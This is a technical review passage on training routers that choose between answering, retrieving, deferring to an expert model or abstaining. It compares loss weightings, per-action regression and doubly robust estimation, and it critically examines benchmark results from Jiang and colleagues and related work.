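The main tests used CIFAR-100 and two medical image sets, PathMNIST (colon tissue) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions). On clean data, the methods performed similarly. With noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist expert, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. Predicting the difference in correctness did better in two of these settings but failed with the PathMNIST specialist, possibly from overfitting. In the noisy-label and rare-class settings, the learned rules were trained on clean data that the base model had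 never seen, so some of their advantage over plain confidence may come from those data.

Soen and colleagues also repeated the dog-specialist test on ImageNet. The base model alone was right on 67.57% of images. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when each system had to defer a quarter of the images:

| Deferral rule | Expert trained on all images | Expert trained on dogs and 4% of other images | Expert trained on dogs and 2% of other images |
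| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 68.38 | 61.45 | 59.20 |
| Base model's confidence | 70.01 | 63.69 | 62.94 |
| Two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues (2023) | 69.37 | 62.08 | 61.18 |
| Predicted difference in correctness | 70.17 | 66.12 | 65.42 |
| Predicted confidence of the expert | 70.36 | 65.25 | 64.79 |
| Density ratio, equal temperatures | 70.17 | 66.46 | 65.93 |
| Expert alone | 70.79 | 43.07 | 34.10 |

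With a generalist expert, deferring by confidence came within 0.4 points of the best rule. With half the images deferred, it reached 70.92%, slightly more than the expert achieved alone. This fits the analysis by Jitkrittum and colleagues.

With a specialist, the density-ratio method did best of the rules in the table, but every rule did worse than never deferring. Dogs make up only 119 of the 1,000 classes, so a system that must defer a quarter of the images sends many to a specialist that cannot classify them. The two specialist columns show how much harm each rule does at a forced deferral rate, but not how much a system would gain if it could choose its own rate.

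The forced deferral rate may also explain why the versions with a consistency proof did worse than the one in the table. With the 4% specialist, they reached between 64.67% and 65.75%. Soen and colleagues conclude that departing from the theory can help when data are limited. But their theorem ties each fee to one threshold, and probably no fee of zero or above would justify deferring a quarter of the images to an expert this poor.

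## Adapting both methods to four actions

Jiang and colleagues adapt both methods to a router that can answer, retrieve, defer or abstain. They train only the router and leave the base model and the expert unchanged. Each training input comes with a complete row of the loss matrix and a list of features. In the image tests, the features are about 40 numbers from the models' outputs, such as the confidence of each answer and whether the answers agree. Some of these numbers exist only after the system has run every action, including calling the expert.

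Consider a kind of X-ray on which exactly one of the two models is always right. Half the time it is the base model and half the time the specialist, and the features give no hint which. Suppose also that the right answer is grounded and that the image contradicts the wrong one. Leaving out retrieval to keep the rows short, the losses are:

| | Answer | Defer | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
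| Base model right | 0.05 | 2.115 | 1.00 |
| Expert right | 2.05 | 0.115 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.115 | 1.00 |

The router should abstain on these X-rays, although in hindsight abstaining is never the best action for any one of them.

### Row replication

The adaptation of the Mozannar–Sontag method turns the loss matrix into an ordinary classification problem with weights:

1. For each training input, compute the cost margin of every action.
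2. Copy the input's features four times, once with each action as the label.
3. Give each copy the cost margin of its action as a weight.
4. Fit a multinomial logistic regression to all the copies. This model gives each action a score that is linear in the features.
5. For a new input, choose the action with the highest score.

Logistic regression minimises the weighted sum of −log p over the copies, where p is the softmax score of the copy's label. With the usual penalty on large coefficients, the whole objective is

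Σ_i Σ_a (max_b ℓ(x_i, b) − ℓ(x_i, a)) × (−log p_a(x_i)) + ‖θ‖² / (2C),

where i runs over the training inputs, a and b run over the four actions, and θ holds the coefficients. The double sum is the general surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag, with four actions in place of K labels and deferral. Only the penalty is new. Jiang and colleagues try C = 0.3 and C = 1.0, and the smaller value gives the stronger penalty. The size of the losses now matters as well as their ratios, because doubling every loss has the same effect as doubling C.

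In the X-ray example, the cost margins are:

| | Answer | Defer | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model right | 2.065 | 0 | 1.115 |
| Expert right | 0 | 1.935 | 1.05 |
| Average | 1.0325 | 0.9675 | 1.0825 |

Abstaining has the largest average margin, so by the consistency proof for the general surrogate it has the highest softmax score at the optimum. The scores are 0.335 for answering, 0.314 for deferring and 0.351 for abstaining. Abstaining leads answering by only 0.016, and a linear model with a penalty may not reproduce that gap.

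The copying is much older than the surrogate. In *An iterative method for multi-class cost-sensitive learning* (2004), Abe, Zadrozny and Langford used it to expand the training data, as one step of a method for multi-class problems with unequal costs. In *Reduction from Cost-sensitive Multiclass Classification to One-versus-one Binary Classification* (2014), Lin derived the same weighted copies differently and identified the result as Abe, Zadrozny and Langford's algorithm. Lin also mentions a similar 2007 algorithm by Xia and colleagues that used a form of boosting with a logistic loss.

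Lin's derivation explains why the copies work without any reference to a softmax. Suppose a router picks action k and pays the weight of every copy with a different label. If W is the total weight of the row, it pays

W − (max_b ℓ(b) − ℓ(k)) = ℓ(k) + (W − max_b ℓ(b)).

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on which action the router picks, so ranking routers by their weighted errors on the copies gives the same order as ranking them by their losses. Lin proves that a router's excess loss equals a constant times its excess error rate on the expanded data.

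A designer whose software does not accept weights can draw copies at random instead, in proportion to their margins. But such resampling leaves out some observations, repeats others and makes the result depend on chance (*Misaligned by Design*, 2025).

### Why best-action labels cannot teach abstention

A simpler method is to label each input with its lowest-loss action and train an ordinary classifier, but this can miss the action with the lowest expected loss, even if the rows are weighted. *mlr Tutorial* (2016), the manual for a machine-learning package in R, includes this option and calls it naive. In the X-ray example, half the inputs get the label "answer" and half get "defer". Weights can make one kind of row count more than the other, but no row has the label "abstain", so the best score for abstaining is zero whatever the weights. If each row's weight is the gap between its best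 and worst loss, the average scores are 1.0325 for answering and 0.9675 for deferring, so the router answers, at an expected loss of 1.05 instead of 1.00.

Some work on deferral uses one weight per example. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) multiplies each example's training loss by the cost of getting that example wrong. This is correct if every error on an example costs the same and a right prediction costs nothing. But a single weight can't represent abstaining as worse than a right answer and better than a wrong one.

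The X-ray example is extreme, but the problem also arises when abstaining is sometimes the best action in hindsight. Suppose the base model and the expert are each right 45% of the time, independently of each other, and that right answers are grounded and wrong ones contradicted. The expected losses are 1.15 for answering, 1.215 for deferring and 1.00 for abstaining. Answering is the best action in 45% of rows, because it has the lowest loss whenever the base model is right. Deferring is best in about 25% and abstaining in about 30%. A classifier trained on these labels will always answer, since "answer" is the most common label, and its expected loss will be 0.15 higher than if it always abstained. It makes this mistake because the labels don't include how large an action's loss is when that action isn't the best one.

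Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their routers, a small decision tree. They use best-action labels to decide how the tree splits the inputs into groups, but give each group the action with the lowest average loss on its training inputs. A group of the X-rays above would get "abstain" even though none of them has that label. Jiang and colleagues also train boosted-tree classifiers to predict the lowest-loss action directly, but mention no such correction for these, so the classifiers may well abstain too rarely.

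### When several actions succeed

Cost margins have a weakness of their own, which is clearest on easy inputs. If the answers from the base model, from retrieval and from the expert are all right and grounded, the losses are 0.05, 0.10, 0.115 and 1.00. The largest is 1.00, for abstaining, so the weights are:

| | Answer | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.885 | 0 |
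| Optimal softmax score | 0.347 | 0.329 | 0.324 | 0 |

Training on the row clearly discourages the router from abstaining, but it hardly favours any of the other three actions, because several actions do almost equally well. A fee for deferring flattens the label scores of the original surrogate in much the same way, though for a different reason.

The choice matters little on the easy input itself, because the worst of the three successful actions has a cost only 0.065 higher than the best. The effect on other inputs may be more harmful. This row's total weight is 2.735, not much less than the 3.135 of a row in which only the expert is right, although the choice matters far more there. If the base model is right on most training inputs, much of the total weight goes to keeping three scores nearly equal. A linear model with a penalty may then fail to raise the deferral score enough on the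 few inputs that need it.

The target is fairly soft even in the row where only the expert is right. The losses in that row are 2.05 for answering, 2.10 for retrieving, 0.115 for deferring and 1.00 for abstaining, which give optimal scores of 0.016, 0, 0.633 and 0.351, respectively.

Lin reports, citing the 2004 paper, that training directly on the weighted copies does not work well in practice. Lin's explanation is that the same input appears with several labels, which many learning algorithms handle badly. On the easy input above, the best choice still incurs 1.785 in weighted errors, compared with 1.835 for retrieving, so nearly all the error on the copies is unavoidable. The objection probably has less force for logistic regression, whose loss can fit a mixture of labels, than for algorithms that try to separate the classes cleanly, though the target is flat in either case.

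### Other weightings

With only two actions, one copy of each input is enough. The worse action has a margin of 0 and the better one has a margin equal to the difference between the two losses, so the copy takes the better action as its label and that difference as its weight. The average weight for answering minus the average weight for deferring then equals the expected loss of deferring minus the expected loss of answering. With a third action, the action with the middle loss can also have a positive margin, which a single copy leaves out.

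One solution is to go back to pairs. For every two actions, Lin trains a binary classifier whose label is the action with the lower loss and whose weight is the loss difference. Four actions need six such classifiers, and the router picks the action that wins the most comparisons. The weights in the X-ray example are:

| Comparison | Base model right | Expert right | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
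| Answer or defer | answer, 2.065 | defer, 1.935 | answer |
| Answer or abstain | answer, 0.95 | abstain, 1.05 | abstain |
| Defer or abstain | abstain, 1.115 | defer, 0.885 | abstain |

Abstaining wins both of its comparisons. With ideal classifiers, the best action always wins all of its comparisons, because each one goes to the action with the lower expected loss. Within each comparison, no two copies of an input have different labels. This removes the ambiguity that Lin blames for the poor results, although similar inputs may still have different labels.

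An older pairwise method, weighted all-pairs, does fail on the example. *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, by Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, uses it to reduce problems with several classes and unequal costs to binary ones. The method shrinks the differences between a row's higher losses before using them as weights. The stretch of loss just above a given level counts half if two actions have losses at or below that level, and a third if three do. Answering still beats abstaining by 0.95 when the base model is right, but abstaining beats answering by only 0.525, instead of 1.05, when the expert is right. Answering therefore wins that comparison, and it also beats deferring, so the router answers. The shrunken weights give a tighter bound on the router's loss in terms of the classifiers' errors, but they no longer add up to differences in expected loss.

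The two pairwise methods did about equally well in Lin's tests on ten standard datasets with randomly generated costs. The difference was significant on only one dataset, where Lin's method was better. Compared with a version that ignored costs, Lin's method was significantly better on seven datasets, tied on two and did worse on one. That last dataset contained spoken vowels, and the version that ignored costs misclassified only 1.1% of them, which left little room for cost information to help. The tests did not include plain row replication, so they do not show whether comparing pairs is better than weighting copies.

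Two further weightings come from Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, who train a router for a fixed set of models. One gives each action the sum of all the other actions' losses as its weight. The other rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and uses 1 minus the loss. In both, as with cost margins, the weight is a constant for the row minus the loss, up to a change of scale. All three therefore choose to abstain in the X-ray example. They differ in how flat a target they produce. On the easy input, with losses rescaled by their largest value there, 2.115, the optimal scores are:

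| Weight | Answer | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost margin | 0.347 | 0.329 | 0.324 | 0 |
| Sum of the other losses | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.070 |
| 1 minus the rescaled loss | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.155 |

The cost margin gives the sharpest target of the three, and Lin proves that no other weighting of this kind gives a sharper one. Adding a constant to every weight in a row makes the target flatter. Subtracting a constant would make it sharper, but the worst action already has a weight of 0, and a negative weight would reward the model without limit for lowering that action's probability.

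Cortes and colleagues mainly address actions that are rarely the best. If one model is the right choice for most inputs, a router can do fairly well by always choosing it, and may never learn which few inputs should go to other models. Repeating the rare cases, the standard remedy, would change the distribution that the router is trying to fit. They instead give each model its own confidence margin, the amount by which its score must exceed the others before the training loss on its inputs falls to zero. In a test on MMLU, a set of exam questions, their router sent suitable questions to language models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, while the older method relied too much on expensive models. A four-action router could have the same problem with abstaining or deferring if either is the best choice for only a few inputs.

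### One regressor per action

The adaptation of the method of Narasimhan and colleagues predicts the losses themselves. It is a *plug-in estimator*, which means that it estimates the quantities in the Bayes-optimal rule and then applies the rule as if the estimates were exact:

1. For each action, fit a regression model that predicts that action's column of the loss matrix from the features.
2. For a new input, predict all four losses.
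3. Choose the action with the lowest prediction.

Jiang and colleagues use boosted trees for the regressions. Each model adds the outputs of up to 200 decision trees, each three or four levels deep, and each new tree corrects part of the remaining error. Because the models are trained with squared error, the ideal prediction is the average loss given the features. In the X-ray example, the ideal predictions are 1.05, 1.115 and 1.00, so the router abstains. If the system can only answer or defer, and an error has a loss of 1, the procedure makes the same comparison as threshold correction.

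A short argument limits the damage from bad predictions. For a given input, write L_a for the true expected loss of action a and P_a for the predicted one. Let e be the largest error |P_a − L_a| among the actions, let b be the best action and let c be the action the router chooses. Then

L_c ≤ P_c + e ≤ P_b + e ≤ L_b + 2e.

The first and last steps hold because no prediction is off by more than e. The middle step holds because the router chose c, so the prediction for c cannot be higher than the one for b. Averaging over inputs gives the bound on the router's *regret*, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal rule:

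regret ≤ 2 × E[max_a |P_a(x) − L_a(x)|].

The bound has a factor of 2 because the router may underestimate the loss of the action it chooses and also overestimate the loss of the best one. As with threshold correction, the regret is often much smaller than the bound. If the model in the X-ray example predicts a loss of 0.97 for answering, instead of 1.05, and predicts the other two losses correctly, the router answers and its regret is 0.05, while the bound is 0.16. If every prediction were 0.08 too low, the router would still abstain and have no regret.

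The bound depends on the largest error among the actions, but training reduces the average squared error of each regression. The average largest error is at most the square root of the sum of the mean squared errors. If the predictions for answering, retrieving and deferring each have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and the loss for abstaining is known exactly, the bound is 2 × √0.03, or about 0.35. That is a weak guarantee when many of the differences between actions are 0.05 or 0.065.

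Errors of that size are hard to avoid with little data. The loss of answering in the X-ray example is either 0.05 or 2.05, with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating its average with a standard error of 0.025, half the gap between the average losses of answering and abstaining, takes about 1,600 similar inputs. The largest of Jiang and colleagues' four main benchmarks has 1,145 inputs of all kinds. Still, a wrong choice between these two actions adds only 0.05 to the average loss. When one action's average loss is lower by 1 or more, far fewer examples are enough.

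Fitting each column separately also wastes some information. In the image tests, the same model answers and retrieves, so the two actions will often succeed or fail together. When they do and have the same risk grade, their losses differ by 0.05, even though each loss varies by 2 from one input to the next. A regression on the difference could learn this gap from a few examples, but two separate regressions make separate errors, which can easily be larger than 0.05.

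Per-action regression keeps one advantage of threshold correction, since the designer can add a new charge to the predicted losses without retraining. Under row replication, a new charge changes the weights, so the designer has to refit the logistic regression.

The two adaptations differ in both their training objective and the functions they can fit, since one uses linear scores and the other uses trees. Charusaie and colleagues showed that cost margins work with any consistent classification loss, so a designer could also train boosted trees on the weighted copies. Without such a test, a difference in results between the two adaptations does not show which objective is better.

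### When the log contains only one loss per input

Both procedures need the loss of every action on every training input, but a deployed system normally records only the result of the action it took. Row replication then cannot compute its weights, because the largest loss in the row is unknown.

Some of the missing entries are easy to fill in. Abstaining always has the same loss. If someone later establishes the correct label, the designer can run the base model on the stored input and grade its answer. But the designer can't get a radiologist's answer this way, and running a large model on every past input may cost too much.

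The simplest approach is to fit each action's regression only to the inputs on which the old router chose that action, but those inputs are not a random sample. If the router deferred only hard cases, the data contain almost nothing about how the expert does on easy ones, and the regression has to extrapolate.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, correct for this with a *doubly robust estimator*, a tool from causal inference. They use it to choose among language models and state it in terms of utility. In terms of losses, the estimate for action a on a logged input x is

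r_a(x) + [a was taken] × (observed loss − r_a(x)) / π_a(x).

Here r_a(x) is the regression's prediction, and π_a(x) is the estimated probability that the old router would take action a for input x. The bracket is 1 if the system took the action and 0 if not. The estimate is therefore just the prediction for any action the system did not take. For the action it took, the estimate adds the prediction's error divided by π_a(x), so that each recorded case also represents similar cases in which the system did something else.

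Suppose the old router deferred 20% of the X-rays in the example, at random, and the regression predicts a loss of 0.90 for deferring when the true average is 1.115. A new router that trusted this prediction would defer. The corrected estimates are:

| What the log contains | Share of inputs | Estimated loss of deferring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred, expert right | 10% | −3.025 |
| Deferred, expert wrong | 10% | 6.975 |
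| Another action | 80% | 0.90 |

Their average is 1.115, the true value, so a router trained on them would no longer choose deferring over abstaining. The estimator is "doubly robust" because its average is correct if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. If the predictions are correct, the errors average to zero, so the probabilities do not matter.

Single estimates can be very wrong, as the table shows, and the errors get larger as the probabilities get smaller. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore clip extreme values, which introduces some bias. If the designer replaced the 20% in the example with 50%, the average would be 0.986, and deferring would again appear better than abstaining.

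The method also assumes that every action had some chance of being chosen on every kind of input. A router that always abstains below a fixed confidence breaks this assumption, because its log contains no answers to low-confidence questions. If the setting allows it, the designer can prevent this by choosing actions at random in a small share of cases and recording the probabilities. The features must also include everything that affected both the choice of action and its result. If a nurse sends some X-rays to the radiologist because of something in the patient's history, and the log omits that history, the estimates will be biased.

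Either procedure can use the estimates once they have filled the gaps. A second set of regressions can smooth out the noise. Cost margins also keep the right order on average, because any error in a row's largest loss affects all four weights equally. But noisy rows make the target even flatter. For example, if the estimate for deferring is 6.975 and the other two estimates are correct, answering and abstaining get weights of 5.925 and 5.975.

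Tsiourvas and colleagues tested several ways of using logged data on SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 language models. They kept the result of one model per prompt and hid the rest. Utility is accuracy minus a price times the cost of the call, multiplied by 100:

| Training method | Utility at price 0 | Utility at price 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results of all models available | 85.99 | 66.97 |
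| Separate predictions of accuracy and cost, no correction for the log | 66.88 | 54.08 |
| One regression per model | 83.34 | 63.19 |
| Regression on doubly robust estimates | 83.54 | 63.58 |
| Classification with the estimated best model as label | 84.20 | 64.03 |
| Expected loss under the router's softmax scores | 84.97 | 65.51 |

The method in the last row minimises the sum of each model's softmax score times its estimated loss. Like the straight-line loss of Mao and colleagues, this sum is lowest when the best choice gets the whole score, so its target isn't flat. The method came within about 1.5 points of the router that had every model's results. Best-action labels also did reasonably well, but this test had no option like abstaining, which can be best on average without being best in any single row of data.

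Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute the poor result in the second row to ignoring how the old router chose. But the doubly robust estimates improved on one plain regression per model by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

The simulated log also broke one of the method's own assumptions, because a model's result was more likely to be kept when that model was more accurate on the prompt. If accuracy is 0 or 1, a right answer was about 2.7 times as likely to be logged as a wrong one, even between prompts with identical features. A model that is right on half of such prompts would be right in about 73% of its logged results, and none of the methods in the table can detect this. The bias inflates every model's logged accuracy, which may be why the routers still chose well between models. It would do more damage in a system that can abstain, because the loss from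 abstaining is fixed and every other action would look better than it is.

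## What tests of four-action routers have found

Jiang and colleagues tested both adaptations on benchmarks where they could run every action on every input, so they had no missing losses to estimate. They mainly asked how finely a router should distinguish between inputs when it has only a few hundred training examples. A *fixed action* is the same for every input. A *partition router* sorts inputs into a few groups and assigns one action to each group. A *per-input router*, the kind that both adaptations produce, scores the actions separately for each input.

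Their partition router uses k-means clustering to group inputs with similar features, ignoring the losses. It then assigns each of the 4, 5, 6 or 8 groups the action with the lowest average loss on that group's training inputs. Besides the two adaptations, they trained their own per-input routers, using boosted-tree classifiers and a calibrated logistic regression.

### Benchmarks, features and results

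Jiang and colleagues used 920 questions from HallusionBench, 1,145 from A-OKVQA, whose questions about images require world knowledge, and 203 from FOLIO. They excluded 31 other HallusionBench questions that the base model had left unanswered. The expert on all three, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, differs little from the base model in accuracy. It is 3.7 percentage points more accurate on HallusionBench, 3.4 points more accurate on A-OKVQA and 1.5 points less accurate on FOLIO.

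The router uses 41 features on HallusionBench and 39 on A-OKVQA. Besides the answers' confidence and agreement, these include the variation among ten sampled answers, the effect of blanking out the image, and the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is right. On FOLIO the router uses only 12 features. The judge model's risk grades are used to calculate the losses but are not among the features.

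Jiang and colleagues used nested cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, held one out, and ran a second cross-validation inside the other four to choose among routers. They then refitted the chosen router on all four parts and scored it once on the part they had held out. Doing this for each part, with five different random splits, gives 25 rounds. The average losses were as follows, with lower numbers better:

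| Router | HallusionBench | A-OKVQA | FOLIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed action | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0.752 |
| Partition router, k-means | 0.909 | 0.390 | 0.720 |
| Jiang and colleagues' per-input router | 0.897 | 0.381 | 0.755 |
| Mozannar–Sontag version | 0.920 | 0.388 | 0.748 |
| Narasimhan version | 0.899 | 0.376 | 0.771 |
| Partition router, decision tree | 0.910 | 0.374 | 0.798 |

The best fixed action is abstaining on HallusionBench and answering on A-OKVQA and FOLIO. Every router beat the best fixed action on HallusionBench and A-OKVQA, where the Narasimhan version did about as well as the best per-input router Jiang and colleagues built. On FOLIO, the k-means router did best, and the Narasimhan version did worse than always answering. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a per-input router is worth using only when there is enough data given the strength of the signal, and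 that a coarser router is better with less data.

A partition router's gain over the best fixed action is the sum, across groups, of each group's share of the inputs times the average improvement from using that group's own best action. With four groups on HallusionBench, only one contributed to the gain. It held 27.4% of the questions, and answering them beat abstaining, the best fixed action, by 0.170 on average. This gives a total gain of 0.047, compared with a measured gain of 0.048. The router abstained in the other three groups, so it used only two of its four actions.

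### Why SMS-Spam leaves nothing to gain

The fourth benchmark, SMS-Spam, uses three conventional text classifiers and no language models. The classifiers stand in for answering, retrieving and deferring, and they label 1,114 text messages as spam or not. The one that answers is right 99.1% of the time, and the "expert" is right 97.6% of the time.

Always answering has an average loss of 0.059, of which 0.05 is the operating cost. Another action can do better only on the ten or so messages that the first classifier gets wrong. Abstaining on one of these saves 0.05, and a right answer from another classifier saves about 0.94. A router with perfect foresight would lower the average loss by 0.003, which suggests that another classifier was right on only three or four of the ten. The k-means routers all answered every message, and the best per-input router had an average loss 0.0002 higher than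 always answering.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a weak expert to produce a case with no room for improvement. They note that such cases are rare in ordinary deferral. If the expert is more accurate than the base model by some margin, the expert must be right and the base model wrong on at least that share of all inputs.

### The sample-size threshold

To predict when a per-input router will pay off, Jiang and colleagues analyse a simpler one. It gives each answer a score, sends the lowest-scoring fraction of inputs to a fallback such as abstaining, and answers the rest. They show that the measured gain over always answering has the right sign, with high probability, if the number of examples n satisfies

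n ≥ 2α(1 − α) log(2/δ) / (qβ²).

- α is the score's AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.
- β is α minus the break-even error rate, (L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r), above which the fallback is better than answering.
- q is the fraction of inputs that go to the fallback.
- δ is the acceptable chance of getting the sign wrong.

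The router and a policy of always answering differ on only nq inputs, and the router gains if the error rate on those inputs is above break-even. With probability 1 − δ, and up to a smaller term, the error rate measured on nq inputs differs from the true rate by at most √(2α(1 − α) log(2/δ) / (nq)). Requiring this bound to be no more than β and solving for n gives the threshold. The number of examples needed quadruples when β is halved and doubles when q is halved.

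On FOLIO, the break-even error rate is 0.95 / 1.50 = 0.633. The best score has an AUC of 0.687, which leaves a β of 0.053. With q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the threshold's numerator is 2 × 0.687 × 0.313 × 3.69 = 1.59 and its denominator is 0.3 × 0.0528² = 0.00084. This gives a threshold of 1,898 examples, and FOLIO has 203. The threshold is only 23 examples for HallusionBench (β = 0.469) and 45 for A-OKVQA (β = 0.246).

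The threshold for FOLIO is uncertain because the AUC of 0.687 was estimated from 203 answers. Its standard error is about 0.037, not much less than β, and moving the AUC by one standard error in either direction puts the threshold anywhere from about 600 to more than 20,000 examples. The formula also somewhat overestimates how many examples are needed. In simulations, 43% to 69% of the threshold was enough to get the sign right 95% of the time. Even at the low end of these ranges, FOLIO has too few examples for the per-input router.

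The threshold measures something narrower than Jiang and colleagues use it for. The proof assumes a fixed score obtained from separate data, so n is the number of examples needed to confirm a gain, not to train a router. The gain is measured against always answering, which is a poor baseline on HallusionBench because always abstaining beats it too. A threshold of 23 there therefore does not mean that 23 examples could show that routing beats the best fixed action.

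The formula also subtracts an error rate from an AUC, which is a different quantity. Jiang and colleagues call the result a proxy and assume that the error rate among the lowest-scoring answers is at least as high as the AUC. That assumption fails on SMS-Spam, where only 0.9% of answers are wrong, so at most 3% of the lowest-scoring 30% can be wrong. The formula would give a positive β, since they list an α of 0.991 and a break-even error rate of 0.95 for abstaining. Because so few answers are wrong, they instead enter β as zero or less for this benchmark.

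They derive a separate condition for the partition router. If a group has share p and its best action saves γ on average, then with five folds, four actions and δ = 0.05, the router will do no worse than the best fixed action on that group if

n ≥ 1.25 × (16σ² + (8/3)Lγ) × 5.77 / (pγ²),

where L is the largest possible loss and σ² bounds the variance of the losses within the group. (A further requirement, that the group contain enough examples, is usually easier to meet.) They do not work this out for FOLIO, but they give most of the numbers. The most useful group contributes pγ = 0.047, and the largest loss is 1.615. Even if the losses in that group did not vary at all, the condition would require about 660 examples. If the group held 19% of the problems and the base model got 80% of them wrong, it would require about 4,200. Both conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so failing them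 doesn't mean that a router will do badly. But FOLIO fails both, and the theory therefore gives no reason to trust the partition router there more than the per-input one.

### How much the FOLIO result can bear

The partition router's lead on FOLIO depends on the kind of partition. A shallow decision tree also sorts inputs into groups, but its loss was 0.798, much higher than the loss from always answering. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because each leaf of the tree contains few examples. On A-OKVQA, the decision tree had the lowest loss of any router in the table, although their theory predicts that per-input routing will do better there. They left the tree out of the main comparison because they had fixed the set of routers in advance, and they describe A-OKVQA as a borderline case.

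Comparing the two adaptations doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either, because only the Narasimhan version uses boosted trees. The trees did better by 0.021 and 0.012 on the two larger benchmarks and worse by 0.023 on FOLIO, as one would expect of a more flexible model whatever its objective. The linear version beat always answering on FOLIO by 0.004, so per-input routing did not fail completely there.

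The k-means router's figures in the table also benefit from hindsight, because they use the number of groups that did best on the test data, which was eight on HallusionBench, four on A-OKVQA and six on FOLIO. When inner cross-validation chose the router in each round, the gain over always answering fell from 0.033 to 0.003 on FOLIO, but by only 0.005 on the other two benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the FOLIO drop to the 4 of 25 rounds in which the selection chose a per-input router, and suggest using the threshold to exclude such routers. Those four rounds could account for the whole drop only if each were worse by nearly 0.19, but the per-input router is on average only 0.035 worse than the six-group partition. The selection chose six groups in only six rounds. Much of the gain probably depended on knowing the right number of groups in advance, which excluding per-input routers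 would not reveal.

The reported uncertainty is too small as well. Jiang and colleagues describe the gain on FOLIO as 4.5 standard deviations, but they measure the spread across five random splits of the same 203 problems, which is a poor guide to how the router would do on new ones. Over all 203, the router reduces loss by 6.6 units, as much as it would by abstaining instead of giving twelve wrong answers. If the router abstains on a fifth of the problems, the standard error from sampling is about 0.02, and the gain is about one and a half standard errors from zero.

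Small changes to the loss matrix can change which router wins on HallusionBench. Jiang and colleagues tried seven settings, raising or lowering the weights on correctness and risk by a quarter and halving or doubling the weight on operating cost. The k-means router overtook the per-input router in two of them, one with more weight on correctness and one with less weight on risk, though by less than 0.005. On A-OKVQA and FOLIO the same router won in all seven settings, but every setting reused the same examples.

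Jiang and colleagues computed the quantities in the threshold after the experiments, from the test folds, so the theory did not predict the winners in advance. They also deliberately gave FOLIO a short list of features so that the signal would be weak and the benchmark would fall below the threshold. FOLIO illustrates what can happen with few examples and weak features, but it is only one case.

Every router in the table runs all three actions to compute its features, but the reported losses include only the cost of the chosen action, which is at most 0.115. Under the loss matrix, running all three costs 0.05 × (1.0 + 2.0 + 2.3) = 0.265 per input, before counting the ten extra samples. Including all three would add at least 0.15 to every router's loss, more than the largest gain over the best fixed action on any of the benchmarks. As tested, these systems are closer to a method for choosing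 among finished answers than to one for saving computation.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a fourth type of router, which follows a fixed rule when some outside signal is confident and otherwise uses a learned router. They used 5,000 questions from TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and only two actions. One predicted an answer from the question and the objects in the image, and the other copied text found by a character-recognition program. Always copying had a loss of 0.846. A per-input router without access to the recognised text did worse, at 0.860, and the fourth type, which copied when the recognition was confident, reached 0.821. The per-input router had far more examples than on any other benchmark, so its failure came from missing information, not a small sample.

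### Other routers with three options

Few other experiments combine several actions, and none of those below uses the same four. In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026), a classifier can predict, pass the case to a stronger "oracle" for a fee, or abstain for a fixed penalty. The method splits the classifier's expected loss into a part that even the oracle would incur, because people disagree about the label, and a part that the oracle would remove. Predicting incurs both parts, routing incurs the first part plus the fee, and abstaining incurs the penalty.

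With a fee of 0.05 for consulting the oracle and a penalty of 0.30 for abstaining, the best action depends on how much of the loss the oracle can remove. If the unavoidable loss is 0.10 and the removable loss is 0.30, predicting costs 0.40 and consulting the oracle costs 0.15, so the system should consult the oracle. If the unavoidable loss is 0.40 and the removable loss is 0.20, predicting costs 0.60 and consulting the oracle costs 0.45, so the system should abstain. The classifier's overall uncertainty alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of case, as with the noisy labels that Jitkrittum and colleagues studied.

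Estimating the two parts requires several human labels for each calibration example. Peale and colleagues sort inputs by predicted class and confidence, with ten bins per class, and average each part within a bin. This is a partition router, and if the fee or penalty changes, only the arithmetic on the stored averages has to be redone. They tested it on CIFAR-10H and on two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and ChaosNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

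On SNLI, with the fee at 0.05 and the penalty varied from 0.1 to 0.8, the three-way router had lower losses than versions that could only predict or route, or only predict or abstain. The evidence that splitting the uncertainty into two parts helps is weaker. The two parts rose and fell together on all three real datasets, and once Peale and colleagues had calibrated the classifier, ranking cases by total uncertainty worked about as well. The oracle in these tests was ideal, since its prediction was the actual distribution of the human labels.

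Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, studied extractive question answering, in which the system must locate the exact passage of text that answers a question. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters could answer on the device or defer to one of two specialists, ALBERT-Base and the larger ALBERT-XXL. The router, a TinyBERT model with 4.39 million parameters, used only the question and its context to choose, without running the other models first. Its surrogate loss weighted each choice by the sum of the other choices' costs. The router scored the start and the end of the answer separately, then added the scores so that one model supplied both.

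On SQuADv1, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA, this router had a lower deferral loss than random allocation at every fee. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues also report that their system had comparable accuracy to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and was at least four times as efficient, measured as computation per unit of exact-match accuracy. That comparison favours their system because its specialists suit the task, while the Llama model is general-purpose.

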